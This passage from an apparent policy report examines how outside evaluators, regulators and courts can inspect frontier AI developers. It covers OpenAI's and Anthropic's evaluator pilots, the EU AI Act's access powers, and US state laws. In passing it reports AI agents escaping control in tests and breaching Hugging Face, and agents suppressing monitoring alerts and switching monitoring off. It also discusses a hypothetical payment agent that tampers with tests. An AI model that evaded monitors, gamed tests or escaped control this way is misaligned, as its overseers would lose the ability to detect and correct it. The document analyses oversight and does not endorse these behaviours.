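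Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic chose Accenture, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. The letter's minimum conditions, as reported in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that a developer shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developer, and no payment should depend on the findings.

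The joint business group appears to breach the condition on commercial business, though the letter leaves room to argue about what counts as significant. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales, and evaluators at Faculty might soften a conclusion for that reason even if nobody asked them to. But Accenture knows how large organisations use AI, and it can afford to invest. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on building evaluation capacity over five years. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators that have no such ties.

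### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It told AFP that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", which would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profit groups, including METR, which would use their own funds.

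METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but some critics still doubt its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If funding and personal connections both count as conflicts of interest, a regulator will have trouble finding qualified evaluators who have neither, because the field is small.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's account of its *Frontier Risk Report* supports her point. METR took no money from the companies but still adjusted its judgement to preserve its relationships with them. Pooled funding wouldn't solve this unless someone other than the developer also decided who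 gets access.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had also said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 22 September, it published principles for outside assessments. These include giving a developer time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

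Negotiations over the details were more difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, or that embedded staff could take information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

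These fears are reasonable, but evaluators often need the same information that a rival would want. Suppose a developer trains its payment agent with a reward for short reasoning. The exact reward might be both a valuable secret and the best evidence that training is making the agent harder to monitor. An evaluator could describe the problem in general terms, but readers couldn't judge how serious it was without the details the developer wants to remove.

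Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they got used to working together. By 8 October, its talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. But if Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could approve or reject its reports, which would be hard to describe as publication without editorial control.

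OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, but that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, but the terms of its July and August pilot with METR and Redwood did not let the evaluators disclose redactions on their own. OpenAI may have changed its practice by October.

Developers can also influence a report without redacting it. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, although they stood by its findings. Some of these edits may have improved the report, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell helpful corrections from concessions.

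### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the time of these negotiations, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak and Balesni had led the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any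 of the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also reports its claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI didn't publicly specify what the researchers had done. It said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

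Outsiders can't tell which account is correct, because the evidence consists of private conversations and an internal investigation that OpenAI hasn't published. The effect on other staff may be the same either way. The three researchers didn't speak directly to KJZZ for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but their letter warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong, if anything, has good reason to be cautious when an evaluator next asks a question.

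### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Evaluator | Question | Length | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Four months, with a team of six | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions and flagged behaviour |
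| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its monitors missed? | A first phase covering that run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents |
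| Goodfire | What do models' internals reveal about problems during training? | An ongoing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Most of these are claims that something is absent, which behavioural tests alone can't establish. Apollo will also have access to training data, rewards and records of internal use, so it can look for evidence that such tests would miss.

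UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. If Apollo found no subversion in two months of internal use, a regulator still wouldn't know whether any occurred the month before. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

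Apollo can suggest which employees to speak to, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employees most likely to approach an evaluator may well be those with a complaint, and under this rule they can't make it in confidence.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in these conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in September, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were outside its scope, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and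 explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, since an engineer may misremember or know only some of the facts. It also lets the company keep an accurate statement out of the report. The right to disclose a refusal is therefore important, because a regulator who saw several refusals on one topic would at least know where to ask questions.

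Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to check the evidence for it.

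Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and office space, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will report publicly what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

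However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Suppose OpenAI's tests reliably caught deception in its released models but missed it in a more capable internal one. This would probably be the exercise's most important finding, but only OpenAI and the committee would know about it. A regulator who read the public report might conclude that the tests worked well.

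METR has more freedom in its pilot, where it can set its own priorities and choose its own searches and experiments, but only for the one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had asked for, which was a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have agreed in principle on another, broader review of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The collaboration may improve OpenAI's models, but a regulator should treat it as help for the developer, not as an independent check.

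### How the pilots compare with an employee's access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be able to talk to employees in any real way, and that none can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. An employee could ask a colleague about an odd result, or look up what people said about it at the time.

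Staff messages would have been especially useful in the Hugging Face case, because the agents' transcripts couldn't show how OpenAI's employees had responded to the early warnings. An evaluator without those messages would have to rely on OpenAI's account of their response.

The pilots also leave out part of the job Amodei described. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests, but in this first pilot it won't investigate whether the company acts on the results when it decides to release a model.

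OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation is new and has no agreed standards. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list, and that they can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what the access covers, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more access than METR had for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol five months earlier.

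The three dismissed researchers see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni says he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He says he asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. His account fits the published terms, though he is in a dispute with the company.

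Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can investigate and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. The different terms also make the results hard to combine. If Apollo reports no sign of subversion and Transluce reports that the alignment tests are sound, a regulator can't assume they examined the same models or the same period.

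OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the White House AI safety accord it signed in September. That may well be true, since the accord calls for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. Altman's promise was more specific, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention it. He still welcomes the pilots as a first step, with credible partners and worthwhile questions. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions, but they haven't finalised the details.

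## What government bodies can demand and observe

OpenAI decides what the evaluators in its pilots may see. A government can sometimes order a developer to hand over what it would prefer to keep, but a power on paper doesn't mean that officials have used it, or that their staff could make sense of a model's activations if they had them. This was roughly the position in late 2026:

| Authority | What it can demand | What it has obtained | Who could interpret it |
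|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and deep access to models | Written answers from developers; an EU agency also tested one restricted model | A safety unit of about 40 people, plus outside experts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing without the developer's agreement | Tests of unreleased models | Its own technical staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing without the developer's agreement | Tests before and after release | Its own technical staff |
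| California | Regular reports, and more in an investigation | Among other things, OpenAI's count of its lost-control incidents | Lawyers and emergency officials, with hired experts |

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

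Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act already requires developers to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). For the payment agent, the AI Office could ask how many runs are behind the claim that the agent rarely tampers with tests, and what the monitor was set to flag, but the developer would write the answers.

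The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

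Article 92 names source code but not weights or activations. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with it. The last of these appears to cover recording and steering activations. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees have. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is white-box access and probably a good deal of outside-the-box access, which is more than OpenAI gave any of the evaluators in its four pilots.

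The power has limits. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the AI Office could hardly demand the weights to check a summary of training data. A developer could also argue in court that the regulation goes beyond the Act, since an implementing regulation can't add to the law it implements. The list doesn't name past transcripts, monitor flags or staff messages, the records that mattered most in the Hugging Face case. But the list is open-ended, and Article 91 covers additional information, so the AI Office could probably get these records if it knew to ask for them.

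The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read the AI Office's test prompts, work out what the office was looking for, and train the next version to pass. This provision does not prevent a model from detecting a test on its own.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would count against it, and Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI might count against Apollo. The regulation doesn't make such ties disqualifying, but if the Commission applied the rule strictly, it would exclude many of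 the people who know how to evaluate models.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. It can also reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. This gives a developer some reason to be candid about evidence the AI Office can't check at the time, because a whistleblower or later incident might expose a false answer.

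### What the Code of Practice says about access

Developers will run or commission most evaluations under the Act. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes how to do them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Office expects companies that don't sign to comply with its chapters in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

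Under Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter, evaluation teams should receive, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, the raw scores behind the model's choice of words, and chains of thought, as well as the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

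Developers should use external evaluators in addition to their own teams, and give them adequate access, information and time. They don't need external evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The commitment depends heavily on the word "appropriate". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that under the Code it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, without specifying what any of these requires in practice. One developer could offer outsiders an API, another could offer activations, and both could claim to comply. The same paper reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far short of 20 working days.

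A developer could also meet the access terms by hiring an evaluator who lacks the skill to use that access. The AI Office has been working on qualification and independence requirements for external evaluators, according to a European Commission workshop notice.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, and the model behind most of them was for internal research. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI hadn't meant its agents to reach the real world, so that exception doesn't obviously apply.

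Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during this phase. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the Act applies to any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts also question how far the powers extend. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of that question.

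Even on its own reading, the Commission seems to have power over a model in testing only after something has gone wrong. If a developer used a powerful model only internally and lost control of it without any effect on Europe, the AI Office might have no grounds to investigate. If the members of parliament are right, the Office might have no grounds to investigate even after a break-in.

### What the Commission has obtained

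Before August, the Commission had to ask developers for access to their models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Talks about Anthropic's Mythos were slower. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that after four or five meetings the Commission still couldn't say whether it would get access, while the British institute had already tested the model.

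Then, in June, Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually got permission to test Mythos, but only after months of negotiation, Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reported. An EU official told AFP that the same thing could happen again. The Commission can now order access, but fining a developer wouldn't help much if American law forbade it to comply.

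The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because the press was reporting them on the 26th. A spokesman told Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said that about ten of the companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and that the other requests concerned copyright. In an October interview carried by Rhein-Zeitung (2026, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*), she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, along with several Chinese firms.

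The safety questions, which are close to those an auditor would ask, cover how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The Commission sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

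Regnier says the rules have already made providers hand over information, but he declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office received raw test results or polished descriptions of company policy. The enforcement reported so far consists of written questions, and Article 92 matters only if the AI Office examines a model. If the formal answers are also inadequate, the office will have met the condition for examining a model on compliance grounds.

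### Britain and the United States rely on agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within a government department and has no legal power to demand a model, so a developer can end its access at any time. AISI still got access to Mythos months before the EU did, which shows that a developer may give more to an institute it trusts, or whose technical help it values, than to an authority that could fine it.

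Agreements of this kind haven't usually included access to a model's internals. In measuring their audit gap, Seth and Sankarapu classed as behavioural the access that AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They left out one-off arrangements, so AISI may have seen more on occasion. AISI's staff would at least know how to work with internals, since AISI helped run the auditing game on deliberate underperformance. The auditors' poor results in that game reflect the state of the science more than AISI's competence.

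The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement didn't mention weights or activations. CAISI needs no agreement to examine models with published weights, such as the DeepSeek models it tested in 2025, so it can inspect the inside of these Chinese models more easily than the inside of GPT-6 Astra.

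CAISI has replaced the Safety Institute, and the UK has renamed its own institute, AISI, from "Safety" to "Security". Seth and Sankarapu see these changes as a retreat from verifying catastrophic risks, but names are weak evidence of that. AISI's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra examined whether the model acted without permission, which is a safety question.

The federal government had slightly more power under a 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't give CAISI or any other agency a right to see a model. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have to pass Congress and overcome opposition from a president who is firmly against regulating the industry.

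Yet the order that restricted Anthropic's models shows that when the US government treats a model as a national security matter, it can stop foreigners from using the model, even though it has no general right to inspect it.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to describe their own conduct. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but SB 53 doesn't require them to use any. Neither law gives officials routine access to weights, activations or logs.

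SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The payment agent's developer could be penalized if it knew that its monitor missed most tampering and told the state otherwise, provided the statement concerned such a risk. But the law gives the state no way to inspect the monitor, so the state would probably learn of the lie only if an employee reported it or an incident prompted an investigation.

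The rule on reporting incidents is narrow. Developers generally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would more likely have to qualify under the part of the definition that covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That part excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

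New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator, which could in time hire the technical staff needed to do more than receive reports.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further than SB 53 but was vetoed. Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped its "teeth", including the safety determination by a third party and the requirement for a means of shutting a model down. They overstate the difference by also listing civil penalties as dropped, since SB 53 has its own. For verification, the loss of the third-party determination is more serious than the loss of the shutdown requirement.

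Illinois's SB 315 brings back something like it, with annual audits from 2028. An audit's value will depend on what the auditor can examine. An auditor who reads only policies and meeting minutes could confirm that the payment agent's developer reviews its monitor every month. To find out whether the monitor works, the auditor would have to plant violations in the system or search the logs.

Two other California proposals concern who audits AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and developers that obtained a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers an incentive to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct and a way to report misconduct. Neither proposal focused on examining a model's internals.

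### Staff who speak out

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

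SB 53's list of protected recipients for employees' reports doesn't include private evaluators, even though they could interpret the evidence better than a state lawyer. The law wouldn't protect an OpenAI researcher who told METR about a gap in the company's monitoring, but it might protect one who told the attorney general. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to their contacts with outside organisations, though their account is disputed.

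The RAISE Act has no comparable protections, so staff in New York have to rely on general employment law. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, Mätzler reports. If an authority mostly receives written answers, a tip from someone who has read the logs could be its best way to learn what else to ask.

### What an investigation can compel

After an incident, officials can use general powers that are not specific to AI. An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and it can ask a court to enforce the demand. It usually argues that a company deceived the public. A voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force, because a developer that advertised that it complied with the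 White House accord and then ignored it might be accused of deception.

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI deceived people about its safety and put them at risk by testing models it knew to be dangerous without enough safeguards or monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair business practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

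The complaint cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI's agents allegedly escaped its control in tests. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that OpenAI itself reported these cases to Bonta's office, and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI published only six incident reports. The two counts may use different definitions, and OpenAI may have found more cases in between. But if the complaint is accurate, state lawyers learned of many more events than the public did from those first reports.

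Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models hide misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. He cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He argues that nobody knows the true extent of the problem because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This allegation is in tension with the rest of the complaint, because much of the evidence reported from it comes from OpenAI's disclosures, and the state would have had less to quote from a developer that investigated or published less.

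OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it published after the breach, its stronger safeguards and its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, to request internal messages and question staff under oath. None of the evaluators in OpenAI's pilots can do this. Discovery could establish who knew about the agents' message board in June and what they did about it. OpenAI can object to requests that are too broad, and a judge can keep trade secrets confidential. A settlement might end the process before the public learns much.

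The financial penalties may matter less than the evidence. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. If the state asked for it and won, a court could include outside monitoring of OpenAI's tests in those changes.

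All of this happens after the harm, and the same powers would be poorly suited to detecting a hidden objective in a model that has not visibly misbehaved.

### Staff, clearances and computing power

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported her answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* before the enforcement powers took effect. AFP has since put the total at around 125. If the whole safety unit studied only the ten or so companies that received safety questions, each company would get about four people. Benifei says this is nowhere near enough.

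Virkkunen says the models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. In remarks reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she added that the Commission had sent companies questions and guidance on how external evaluation should work. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Cybersecurity skills help with investigating a break-in or securing a copy of the weights, but judging whether a probe has learned to detect deception or only double negatives requires different expertise. The people best at this mostly work for developers or for the few organisations that test their models.

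Some evidence also requires security clearance. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know the right answer, which may be classified. National governments can arrange clearance more easily than the AI Office, which recruits from 27 countries and appoints outside experts. A regulator that holds a model also risks having the weights stolen. The Commission requires its experts to maintain security protocols, but a European expert with every necessary clearance could still lose access to an American model if the US government ordered it.

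Computing power may be the easiest of these shortages to fix. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits to investigate one breach. Ten such investigations would cost about $4 million, a lot for a small office but very little compared with what developers spend. Under the July regulation, the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the access a developer provides, and can ask to use the infrastructure that hosts the model. It could then run many tests on the developer's chips without buying its own.

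The EU is also building some capacity of its own. The European Commission promises in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to improve its ability to evaluate the most capable models before release. A related announcement (European Commission, 2026) describes a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, run by ENISA and the Commission's research centre. When the plan came out, Bertuzzi (2026) observed in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that it consisted mostly of recommendations and that Brussels still relied on negotiated access to American models.

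## Proposals for third-party access and for proving the evidence genuine

The European Commission can now order a developer to open a model to inspection. But nobody has settled how much access an evaluator needs, or how the evaluator could tell that the model and its records are genuine. In 2026, researchers, evaluators and developers proposed ways to give evaluators deeper access, to protect the developer's secrets, and to stop a developer from presenting the wrong model or an edited log.

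### The same access as the developer's own testers

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, proposed a parity rule under which outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what a developer's own testers used. A developer that wanted to give less would have to show that the evaluators didn't need equivalent access or that an alternative worked as well.

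The proposal also sets a minimum level of access, including the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. A developer that steers its model to make it less aware of being tested should let evaluators do the same, through an interface that changes the activations on request. An evaluator could give the payment agent the same 1,000 repair tasks twice, once normally and once with test awareness suppressed, and compare how often it tampered. The evaluator would not need to see the weights, but it would have to trust that the developer had found the right direction to suppress and that the server had suppressed it, unless it could also submit its own directions, including random ones as a control.

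Developers would have to build and supervise these interfaces, and some lack staff with the experience to do so. A more serious problem is that parity makes an outsider's access depend on what the developer has done. If a developer never examined its training data for signs of a problem, the rule wouldn't entitle anyone else to examine it. The fixed minimum may therefore help evaluators more than the parity rule does.

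Anthropic has since given six employees of the evaluator METR access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms, announced on 15 October and described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they also have company hardware and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR would therefore find it hard to check how the model behaves with customers, and might struggle to interpret activations without knowing how the model is built.

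Anthropic decides who gets this access. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Some evaluations need less access than an employee has. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites three functions of outside assessments identified by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: confirming that a developer's own evaluations are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding to its capacity. These functions require different access. To confirm the payment agent's tampering rate, an evaluator needs the transcripts and the scoring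 code but not the weights. To look for a hidden objective with its own methods, it needs access to the model's activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. A biology expert who tests what the model knows may need only an API without the safety filters.

Matching evaluators' access to the purpose of an evaluation would keep developers from exposing secrets unnecessarily. But whoever sets the purpose would also determine how much evaluators can see. A developer that invited them only to confirm its calculations could truthfully say they had received everything they needed, even though nobody had looked for a hidden objective in the model.

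### Access levels for the European Code

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access to make the EU Code's "appropriate" access more concrete. Its authors believe these levels match the Code's three standards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, training checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform | Best practice |
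| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Also a detailed description of the developer's tests | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

Evaluators would have at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in capabilities, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the result. According to the paper, developers could offer AL2 immediately because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the risk.

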